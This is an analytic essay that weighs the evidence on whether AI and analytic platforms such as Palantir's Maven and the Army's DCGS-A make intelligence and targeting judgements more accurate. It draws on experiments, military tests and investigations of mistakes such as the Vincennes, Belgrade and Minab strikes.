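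AI may also do worse on the questions policymakers most want answered, such as whether blocking the trading company's shipments would delay the missile programme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary forecasting questions. Newer systems had probably improved, but nobody had yet measured by how much.

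### Matching faces

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is closer to an analyst's question about Victor Lanz, because the answer already exists. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested 57 forensic face examiners on twenty difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person, and had up to three months to finish. Phillips and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same pairs.

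The researchers scored each person and algorithm by the chance that a randomly chosen pair of images showing the same person would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. The 2015 algorithm scored 0.68 and the best 2017 algorithm 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best 2017 algorithm raised the median score to 1.0, higher than averaging the ratings of two examiners.

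This is a clear case of synergy, with trained professionals and a known ground truth. But the test had only twenty pairs, and a perfect score on them can't show how large the advantage is. The examiners also never saw the algorithm's answer, so the result supports averaging independent judgements more than it supports having examiners check the algorithm's answers.

In 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock ran five experiments in which people saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90% accurate, then made the final choice about whether two faces matched. The system's help made people more accurate, but they consistently did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually found easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions. The participants were not forensic examiners, who might have judged better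 when to overrule it.

Face-recognition algorithms have improved a good deal since 2018. In ongoing tests by the American standards institute NIST, the best ones now miss well under 1% of matches between good-quality photographs, at settings that falsely match roughly one pair of strangers in 100,000. An examiner can add very little to that. Blurred surveillance pictures remain much harder, so averaging an examiner's judgement with a current algorithm's might still help with those, provided that the two make different mistakes.

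### Withdrawing data from analysts and a machine

The US Defense Intelligence Agency has compared its analysts with a machine-learning system but published very little about the method. An official, Terry Busch, described the experiment to Defense One in 2020. The analysts and the system had to judge whether a particular ship was in the United States. They reached similar conclusions when they had the ship's tracking signals. The testers then removed the signals, leaving only social media posts and other open reports. The system's confidence then fell more than the analysts' did.

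Busch counted this in the machine's favour, and analysts who stay confident after losing their best source are a worry. But a more cautious forecast isn't always more accurate. Suppose the analysts still say 80% and the machine drops to 60%. If ships turn out to be there in 60% of such cases, the machine has the better expected Brier score, at 0.24 against 0.28. If they are there in 80%, the analysts do better, with 0.16 against 0.20.

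The public account does not give that frequency, any accuracy scores or any indication of how many ships the testers used. It also gives no results for analysts working with the machine. The experiment is a good idea for a test on real intelligence questions, but the agency has released too little to support a conclusion about who should decide.

### A three-way comparison in real decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test advice when the truth can be only partly observed. It used a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person without cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from software that assesses the risk that the person will fail to appear in court or commit another crime.

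Nobody finds out what people required to pay bail would have done if the judge had released them without it. An intelligence agency has the opposite problem, since it seldom learns the truth about companies its analysts have cleared.

Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the judge sees the recommendation in 1,000 cases and releases 700 people without bail, of whom 140 offend. In another 1,000 cases without the recommendation, the judge also releases 700, of whom 150 offend. Because cases are assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. Ten fewer of them went free in the first group, so the judge must have required bail from about ten more of them there. The judge also released ten more people who did not offend (560 against 550). The recommendation therefore led to about 20 more correct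 decisions per 1,000, although the total number of correct decisions is unknown.

Scoring the algorithm alone is harder because the outcome is missing when the algorithm would have released someone the judge detained. Researchers can then often give only a range for its score.

In the trial, the judge kept the final decision. The software's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the software would have made them worse. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The trial covered only one court, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. "Accurate" here means only that the judge required bail from those who would otherwise have offended or failed to appear in court, and a judge may reasonably care more about one kind of mistake than the other.

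An agency could copy this design by hiding the software's recommendation from analysts in a random half of its routine cases. If inspectors visited every company that analysts suspected, the agency could compare the findings from the two halves to see whether the recommendation helped. Inspecting a small random sample of cleared companies as well would let it estimate how often analysts cleared a company wrongly.

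### Whether the analyst should always decide

A rule that the analyst always decides probably reduces accuracy little, if at all, where analysts are more accurate than the software, as the judge was in Wisconsin. Where the software is more accurate, the experiments suggest that the rule will usually make conclusions less accurate than the software's own. Even then, analysts who use the software will probably do better than analysts without it. An agency that must have a person decide, for accountability, can still get most of that improvement.

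The agency could also keep the rule but change how analysts decide. The analyst would first record a probability, then see the software's probability and the average of the two. They would sign either the average or a different figure, giving a written reason for the difference. By scoring past cases, the agency would learn whether analysts' departures from the average helped. If they usually did, the agency would have reason to keep allowing them. If not, it could limit departures to cases where the analyst has evidence that the software lacks.

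The results transfer least well to secret evidence. AI forecasters read public news faster and more widely than people, which helps them in the tournaments. On a closed government network, the same system might have only an informant's report, two satellite pictures and some old customs data. It might no longer match a skilled analyst there, so the agency would have to score it again on its own material.

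Experimenters choose tasks with clear answers, but an analyst with ambiguous evidence may have to judge what a foreign government intends before that government has decided. Without a known outcome to check against, neither the analyst nor the agency can learn whether the person's judgement or the software's output deserves more weight.

Deception also weakens the case for averaging, because it can push the analyst's and the software's estimates wrong in the same direction. Suppose the trading company is guilty and has forged the invoice that shows low-grade sensors. If both estimates rely on the invoice and put the probability of guilt at 10%, the average is also 10%, and its squared error is 0.81. The agreement might also reassure a reviewer. An opponent may instead deceive only one of the two, by writing a document that misleads a language model in a way a person would notice, or by staging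 a scene that fits an analyst's expectations but has no effect on software.

An analyst and software that use the same platform are especially likely to make the same mistakes, since both depend on the records the platform found and merged. Their errors would be more independent if each had some sources the other lacked, but each would then have less information to work from.

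## Evidence from systems in use

Experiments last hours or weeks, but American forces have used analytic platforms in real operations for more than fifteen years. Most public records of that use measure things like how much users liked a system, how often it crashed or how many targets it produced, rather than whether it made conclusions more accurate.

### Palantir in Afghanistan

By early 2012 American officers in Afghanistan were asking for Palantir's software to help them find buried bombs. In February General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to judge how well it performed. The Washington Times (2012) obtained internal documents about the evaluation. The command's 50-page report, dated 25 April, praised Palantir and criticised the Army's own system as too slow. On 29 June an Army colonel replaced the report with a less favourable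 version dated May, and a memo from Afghanistan ordered every copy of the original destroyed.

Congressman Duncan Hunter accused the Army of protecting its own system, but an investigating officer did not find that anyone had improperly tried to promote it. According to the Army's written answers in TheBlaze's *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army from 'For the Record'* (2014), the change was meant to describe Palantir's strengths and weaknesses properly.

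The May version left out a paragraph on how Palantir let analysts search several databases at once, along with recommendations to install more of the software and to set up formal training. It kept a supervisor's complaint that the Army's system was "overcomplicated", but moved it to the back. In November, The Washington Times said the original report contained a field survey. Surveys record users' opinions, and none of the passages made public compares analysts' conclusions with what soldiers found in the ground, so the dispute has little to do with how accurate those conclusions were.

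The Army could have made that comparison. Unlike the answers to most questions in intelligence work, the location of a buried bomb often becomes known, either when soldiers dig it up or when it explodes. A fair test would have compared the share of bombs found in time by similar units with and without Palantir. But the units that had it were not a random sample. Nextgov's *Army greenlights controversial intelligence system* (2012) reports that the Army had received 13 requests for Palantir and met nine. A unit that asked for it may have faced more bombs or had keener intelligence officers, so its results could have looked worse or better for reasons unrelated to the software.

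Some Palantir users gave detailed accounts. One analyst told The New Republic about discovering four earlier, unsuccessful attacks with the same type of device, and said that in six combat deployments they had never been able to assemble that much detail. This is good evidence that Palantir made some connections easier to find, but not of how often those connections were right. A false link can look as impressive as a true one, and analysts remember a successful search but seldom learn which links the software missed.

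Users also disagreed. Colonel Dave Pendall, a former division intelligence officer in eastern Afghanistan, told reporters that the Army's system had met his needs (The Washington Times, 2012). In a 2013 Government Accountability Office review, users said that Palantir was easier to operate and saved them time. An Army general replied that Palantir performed only 8 to 10% of the functions the Army needed (The Washington Times, 2013). Special operations users called it "highly effective" (Military.com, *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software*, 2013).

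User ratings can show whether people are able and willing to use a system. Users can also report whether it saves them time, although timing their work gives better evidence. They cannot judge accuracy well, because they do not see the relevant records that a search fails to return.

### Crashes and barriers in the Army's own system

The Army's rival system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), collects reports from hundreds of sources and organises them into people, units, vehicles, events and so on. In 2012 DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, judged a new version to be "not operationally effective, not operationally suitable, and not survivable". Its reasons were mostly unrelated to the intelligence the system produced.

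The testers called the system ineffective because most of the data was at the Secret level, but the Army had put the tools for combining reports in a more highly classified area, behind wire and guarded entrances. Analysts spent their time moving people and data between the two. The testers also found the system unsuitable, largely because a failure or a server restart interrupted important work every eight hours on average, and not survivable, because it was vulnerable to cyberattack. The Army then removed the highly classified part and fielded the rest.

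By 2015 the average time between major failures had risen from 16 hours to 28. If failures occur at random, an analyst's chance of getting through a twelve-hour shift without one rose from about 47% to 65%. This improvement can affect conclusions indirectly, because analysts who lose their notes may not reconstruct them fully. During preparations for a test that year, two failures of a tool for handling informants' reports destroyed an estimated 130 hours of work, and its users switched to older software. But reliability does not guarantee accuracy, because a system that never crashes could still merge the records of two different men called Victor Lanz.

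### A test with planted storylines

The test, held at Fort Bliss in Texas in May 2015, came closer to measuring accuracy than any other published test of these systems. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes a brigade fighting a fictional war against a partly live, partly simulated enemy. The testers wrote ten storylines, such as someone setting up a bomb factory, and produced intercepted calls, satellite pictures and reports to match. They hid this material among terabytes of other intelligence, some of it adapted from real wars. Because the testers knew the truth, they could check whether analysts found the clues and interpreted them correctly.

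The analysts did well on the five storylines about insurgents. They found the bomb factory much sooner than expected, so the enemy set up a second one, and then a third. They also uncovered a plot to kill a mayor, but the brigade commander decided other operations were more important and did not intervene. If the analysts had been scored only on what happened to the mayor, they would have lost marks despite giving a correct warning.

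The results for the other five storylines, about conventional forces, were less clear. The brigade tracked enemy troops and vehicles accurately but sometimes assigned them to the wrong enemy unit. At one point the analysts thought the enemy's reserve had moved, when they were looking at a different force. They had located the reserve correctly by the end of the test.

DOT&E says that daily meetings confirmed the discovery of clues to all ten storylines. But it had too little data to evaluate one storyline and could confirm the expected analytic work on only two of the five conventional storylines, so the score of ten out of ten is not reliable. The Army's testers delivered 6,090 files in 275 folders, but only 61 of the 113 planned measures had enough data for a quantitative evaluation. The other 52 included the percentage of records that the software matched correctly, which would have shown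 how often it made mistakes like the one about Victor Lanz.

No other brigade faced the same storylines with older tools, so the test could not show how much the software contributed. This brigade had also trained with the system in several stages over the preceding months. DOT&E reasonably concluded that well-trained people could use the system to find relevant information and draw accurate conclusions, but the same people might have done so with other tools. The brigade commander estimated that the system produced useful reports in hours instead of days or weeks.

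The software usually passed on target locations accurately, but it could still direct fire at a place where there was no target. In 25 of 29 usable records, the location that reached the artillery's computers was within 500 metres of the one in the target message. But the incoming reports were typically already one to two kilometres off, and in the 91 cases that the testers could time, the median delay between receiving a report and sending the target message was about half an hour. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour can travel ten kilometres in that time.

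Some faults were easy to notice. One tool calculated that certain enemy units had lost more than 100% of their strength. The weather tool made inaccurate forecasts because it could not read three-letter station codes, and the brigade's weather officer used an Air Force website instead. Analysts are less likely to catch an error that looks plausible when they have no second source to check it against.

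Opinions of the system depended on rank and workload. The brigade's commander and staff were enthusiastic, but battalion staff said it helped little once fighting began, and some of them followed the battle with pencil and paper. The system scored "low-marginal" on the standard usability questionnaire.

The Army later chose Palantir to build a replacement for part of DCGS-A, and planned to test it in October 2022. DOT&E refused to approve the test plan, as it explains in its *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for 2023. The Army intended to rely on testers' observations, surveys, interviews and pictures of users' screens, which DOT&E considered "not adequate to determine the accuracy or completeness" of the software's picture of the battlefield. The Army had no method for checking whether the software imported data correctly, or whether the resulting analysis reflected that data.

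The Army went ahead with a less formal test. There were signs that Palantir's analytic tools might work well with an adequate database, but the software had limited ability to import data from the required sources. Ten years after the dispute over the Afghanistan report, the Army still had no public measurement of whether Palantir's software made its analysts more accurate.

### Maven's output and accuracy

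Maven began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines that kind of image recognition with intelligence reports, maps and other data. It marks possible targets. It can also propose which weapon to use against each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

Maven's most quoted result comes from a 2024 case study by Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed and used the system in a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell had about 20 people and reportedly matched the output of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

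A hundredfold reduction in staff is large even if the estimate is several times too high. But the comparison is between exercises and a real war about two decades earlier, and much besides Maven had changed in between, including the sensors, the networks and the way the corps organised its work. The cells may not have done exactly the same jobs either. The comparison also measures only output, so it doesn't show whether the smaller cell chose the right targets as often as the larger one.

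The head of the agency then responsible for Maven said in March 2026 that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people split these evenly and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that one operator could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The higher speed could mean either that the software saves the operator some tedious work or that the operator examines each target less carefully.

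Bloomberg also published one of the few accuracy figures for Maven. Analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The figures do not include how often either mistook something else for a tank. They are more than two years old, and the software has probably improved since, but no newer comparison seems to be public.

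Software that is worse than an analyst at finding tanks in any one picture may still help analysts find more tanks, because it can search pictures that nobody has time to open. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over a large set of pictures. The software searches every picture and marks 60 of the tanks. Analysts who check only the marks recognise 84% of those 60, or about 50.

| Share of images that analysts have time to search | Tanks found by analysts alone | Tanks found by checking the software's marks |
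|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 50 |
| 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 84 | 50 |

Maven would therefore help a unit that had far more images than it could search by eye, and harm one that could have searched them all. In snow, the software would help only if analysts had time to search less than about 30% of the images. The example assumes that analysts can also check all the software's false alarms, which depends on the missing figure.

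### Maven's spread and the war with Iran

Maven had more than 20,000 active users by March 2026, four times as many as two years earlier. That month the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. The change was due by the end of September, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

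In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) adds that the department was finding uses for it in logistics, readiness and budgeting. In October a new licence gave the whole Marine Corps access to it.

This growth shows that senior officials value Maven, but its users may have had little choice, because it replaced earlier systems. The growth also makes accuracy harder to study, because once every command has the same platform, researchers can no longer compare analysts who use it with similar analysts who don't.

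Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Cipher Brief puts the total at roughly 13,000 targets over the 38-day campaign, with AI combining the targeting data. That is about 21 targets an hour in the first four days and 14 an hour over the whole campaign. Maven may not account for all of that speed, since armed forces usually draw up many of their targets before a war starts.

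A count of targets doesn't show how many the analysts identified correctly. Pictures taken after a strike can confirm that a bomb hit the intended building, but often can't confirm that the building was a headquarters. Even if 99% of the identifications were right, 130 of the 13,000 targets would have been misidentified. Reports of mistaken strikes can show that errors happened, but not how often, or how many there would have been without Maven.

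The same problem affects Maven's work with documents. Officials told Military Times that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that many pages at two minutes each would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day. People could check only a tiny fraction of it, so the Pentagon would need to test random samples for mistranslations and omissions. It has not published results from any such tests.

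### How little approval can involve

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. Interviews in May 2026 suggest that the human role can shrink to approval alone. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) reports that a military can automate parts of the process to the point where an operator approves a target and the system completes the link between sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

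A Palantir representative gave another example, in which the platform sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, said a human remained in the loop but the system could adapt to as much automation of targeting as a military wanted, within the law.

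Palantir's early case for its software was based on what people do better than machines. In these examples, the customer decides how much of the work to leave to people. The pilot can refuse but may not have seen any of the evidence that the target is a missile launcher and not a lorry, so the pilot's approval is a weak check on the intelligence.

Removing earlier checks could let many more errors through. If three people each independently caught 40% of wrong targets, about 22% would get past all three, compared with 60% past one person alone. The difference would be smaller if all three looked at the same screen and tended to miss the same things. Janes reports what Palantir's staff said and demonstrated, which is evidence of what the software can do. Janes did not measure how often operators approve a wrong target, or whether they do so more often on a phone.

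### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published more direct comparisons of people and machines. Its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) concern battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Participants decided, for example, which aircraft and weapons to send against a target. Software companies supplied tools that suggested plans, and the Air Force compared these plans with those of teams working without the tools.

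According to the official account of the second trial, held in 2025, the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered about thirty times as many options as the human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The Air Force said the machines' error rate was similar to that of people. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* likewise calls the recommendations "comparably accurate", a weaker claim than the one in its headline.

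The software did much better in the official results of a later round. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's options.

These figures compare the best tool with typical people. A fairer comparison would pick the best tool on one set of problems and test it on another, because a tool that comes first is likely to have had some luck. The 48% also refers to all the options that people proposed, while a commander carries out only one. If a team offers three options and each independently has a 48% chance of being valid, at least one will be valid about 86% of the time, and a good commander may well pick it. To measure the software's effect, the Air Force would need to score the plans that commanders chose with and without it.

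Without those scores, it is hard to assess the official claim that people and machines together decide better. The U.S. Space Force writes that AI lets operators make "faster and smarter decisions". The published numbers are good evidence that decisions are faster. They are also encouraging evidence of the quality of the software's suggestions, but they provide much less evidence about the quality of the decisions people made with them.

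Planning an air battle also differs from intelligence analysis. An expert can check a plan against known facts, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach the target, and several plans may be equally good. Whether a trading company is buying missile parts is a question with one right answer, which the company is trying to hide. Software that can produce 300 workable plans in three minutes might also produce 300 plausible explanations of the company's behaviour without making it clearer which is true.

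### What analysts report about trust

Interviews come closer to analysts' own work. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute has run several studies with people in British national security. In *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), Anna Knack and colleagues found that what analysts need to know about a machine-learning model depends on how they are using it. Someone sorting through thousands of messages may not need each result explained, but someone who relies on a single result in a report has more reason to want an explanation.

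A second CETaS study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), looked at the people who receive intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers, commissioned it with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Megan Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI was a valuable tool for analysts but could add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence. They recommended training for decision-makers, including short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings.

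These recommendations sound sensible, and the studies are useful evidence of what analysts and officials want to know. Whether that information improves their judgement is a separate question. In Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction experiment, knowing a model's confidence did not improve participants' judgement.

Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals to describe incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The most common factors were how well the tool performed and whether they could understand its output. Most incidents involved more than one factor. Trust also depended on other people, including the tool's developers and those who used its results, and on whether analysts had taken part in its development.

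This method is good at uncovering reasons that a laboratory experiment might miss. An agency that wants analysts to adopt a tool could learn from such accounts to involve them early. But people choose memorable incidents, so their accounts reflect only the performance they noticed. An analyst may stop trusting a tool that is right 95% of the time after one embarrassing mistake, or come to trust a worse one because its developer is easy to reach. To find out whether trust was deserved, researchers would have to record analysts' trust at the time and compare it with the tool's accuracy on questions whose answers later became known.

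Edmondson, the naval intelligence analyst who warned about platforms that reward speed, describes a danger that such interviews might not reveal. He argues that the structure of the digital environment puts pressure on judgement without anyone intending it, and that tradecraft must account for what this environment selects for. For example, a manager can easily count finished reports and how many people open them. An analyst who spends a week establishing that the evidence is too weak for a conclusion has little to show by either measure. Analysts who want to do well may learn to reach conclusions sooner without deciding to lower their standards.

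Edmondson recommends that analysts state explicitly which "posture" they have chosen, presumably meaning whether a question calls for a quick answer or for restraint. He argues from professional knowledge and does not measure error. An agency could test part of his argument by scoring similar forecasts made before and after a new platform arrived. If he is right, the later forecasts should include more claims that were confident but wrong, although a change in world events could produce the same pattern.

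Speeding up analysis may also save less time than expected. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst can receive machine-generated connections in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources. If analysis takes six hours and these checks take eighteen, software that halves the analysis time reduces the total only from 24 hours to 21. Managers who want to save more time will have to shorten the checks, which are where colleagues are most likely to notice a mistake.

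### Secrecy, vendors and missing comparisons

The Pentagon may know more about Maven's accuracy than it has published. Its records of which targets Maven suggested, which ones people rejected and what later proved true would be very informative, but an opponent could also use them to learn how to hide. That is a good reason for secrecy, so the lack of public error rates isn't evidence that they are high. But officials can still choose which numbers to release, and when they announce 2,000 targets in 96 hours without saying how many were misidentified, they give outsiders a selective account.

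Poor data collection, as well as secrecy, limits the evidence. In the 2015 test of DCGS-A, the Army's testers had planted the answers but did not organise their data well enough to score the system. DOT&E has recommended automatic data collection since 2014, and the Army still lacked it in 2023. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts that would reduce DOT&E's staff by about half, which is unlikely to improve testing.

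Vendors have the best access to their systems but also the strongest reason to present them well. Many of the figures on Maven come from Palantir's demonstrations or from officials speaking at its events. These figures may be correct, but the company chooses the case it demonstrates, and a capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour does not show how many of them are good. Military users are not fully independent either, because officers who have spent years introducing a system have a stake in its success. CSET does not share the vendor's incentive, but its study depended heavily on access to those users and on what they reported.

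The most serious gap is the lack of comparison groups. The armed forces could have created them cheaply by introducing Maven to units in random order and giving every unit the same planted storylines, as at Fort Bliss. If units without Maven reached the right conclusion on 60% of the storylines and units with it on 75%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 150 attempts in each group, for example 15 units with ten storylines each, and more if some units are consistently better than others. The storylines would have to include false merges and forged documents, because an opponent will supply those in any real war. Nearly every command now has Maven, but the Pentagon could still run the test by withdrawing it from half of the units for a two-week exercise.

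## Case reports of intelligence and targeting errors

Armed forces publish few accuracy figures for their software, but governments investigate disasters. Investigators can recover data, question the people involved and work out what each of them saw. By then they also know the right answer, so they can often tell whether a judgement went wrong because of missing data, a failed search, a wrong machine output, a wrong human inference or a failed check. Most investigators work for the government that made the mistake, so they may judge senior officials or an expensive system less harshly than an outsider would.

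### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. But the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, writes that Aegis wrongly identified it as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much.

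The Navy's investigation supports neither account, because Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft. Fogarty (1988) reports in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* that the system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit it. The only transponder code it recorded was 6760 in Mode III. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so the data fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

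The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. An operator had identified the aircraft as an F-14 after a separate readout showed Mode II 1100, a military code that the ship's intelligence linked with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But the readout kept picking up signals from around the airport instead of following the track, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code. The operator, not Aegis, attached the code to the airliner, a mistake that the readout's design made easy.

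The belief that the aircraft was descending came from a petty officer, who first reported it 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. His own console showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggests that stress made the petty officer fit what he saw to the attack he expected, or that he read out the aircraft's range and others took it for the altitude. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

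Several of the crew later remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. It was at nearly 13,000 feet, and fell past 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the recording, investigators might well have believed the crew, which is a reason to be careful with analysts' memories of their own past judgements.

It is less clear that accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. Crowe doubted that the altitude report determined the captain's decision, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report might have been pivotal. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless, but his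 ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

Fogarty recommended giving the large screens an option to show altitude and looking for a way to make the separate readout follow the selected aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the Vincennes and three other military cases, puts more weight on the years before the accident. It argues that choices that procurement officials and contractors made during software development were central to how the software contributed to the risk. The crew had accurate but poorly displayed data, and nobody checked a report that the data contradicted, so the accident is a poor example of either too much or too little trust in a machine.

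### Buildings that the databases had wrong

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber working from wrong target data hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony by its director, George Tenet, explains that an intelligence officer had the target's street address but needed coordinates. None of the officer's three maps showed the building, so the officer estimated its position with a land-navigation method too imprecise for bombing and picked out the embassy by mistake.

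Reviewers then looked for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near those coordinates. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old address, four miles away. Another check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had put into the database. Tenet's testimony calls this a circular process, since it could only show that the two entries matched.

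Some American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer, who had heard about the target by chance, remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. When he called again on the night of the attack, the aircraft was already on its way. People in Europe thought he meant the building was a different but still legitimate target belonging to the same agency.

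A similar mistake seems to have led to the attack on a primary school in Minab at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, so the findings come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials put the number of children killed at 123, while a UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead in all.

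The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database.

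The software's role is not established. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. The public findings do not show that Maven malfunctioned. They also do not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out.

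It is also unclear whether the staff would have caught the mistake without Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checking, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag reasons to reject a target. Such a tool might have found the 2019 note if someone had connected the two systems. There is no public information on how many other outdated records it would find or how many false alarms it would raise. Minab appears to be the only mistaken strike of the war with published findings about target data or analytic software.

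### Reports that nobody connected, and reports that people misread

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, but his bomb failed to go off properly. Five weeks earlier his father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. American agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks. The White House's review, published in January 2010, concluded that the government had enough information to potentially stop the plot, but that nobody had put it together.

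Part of the problem was search. An official misspelled Abdulmutallab's name, so the State Department at first believed he had no valid American visa. Staff responsible for watchlists did not search every database available to them. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2010) found that some FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports and that the agencies' search tools were inadequate. This case gives the makers of analytic platforms a better argument than any other here, because the records existed and better software could have brought them together.

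Even so, the White House thought that the correct spelling alone would not have led officials to cancel the visa. Somebody would first have had to connect the young man with the plot. Analysts were concentrating on the threat to American interests in Yemen, and no one had clear responsibility for following up every lead. A looser search would also have produced many more false leads, and the one to pursue would have been obvious only in hindsight.

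In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that almost all of the agencies' pre-war judgements about these weapons were wrong. The agencies had little recent information from inside Iraq. Much of what they believed about biological weapons came from an informant known as Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence handled him and refused to let the Americans question him properly. The CIA had serious doubts about him but did not pass them on to the policymakers who relied on his claims.

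Analysts also disagreed about evidence they all had. The CIA thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists thought the tubes were for rockets, and inspectors largely agreed with them after the war. Finding more documents about the tubes faster would not necessarily have settled the dispute, which was over how to interpret the evidence.

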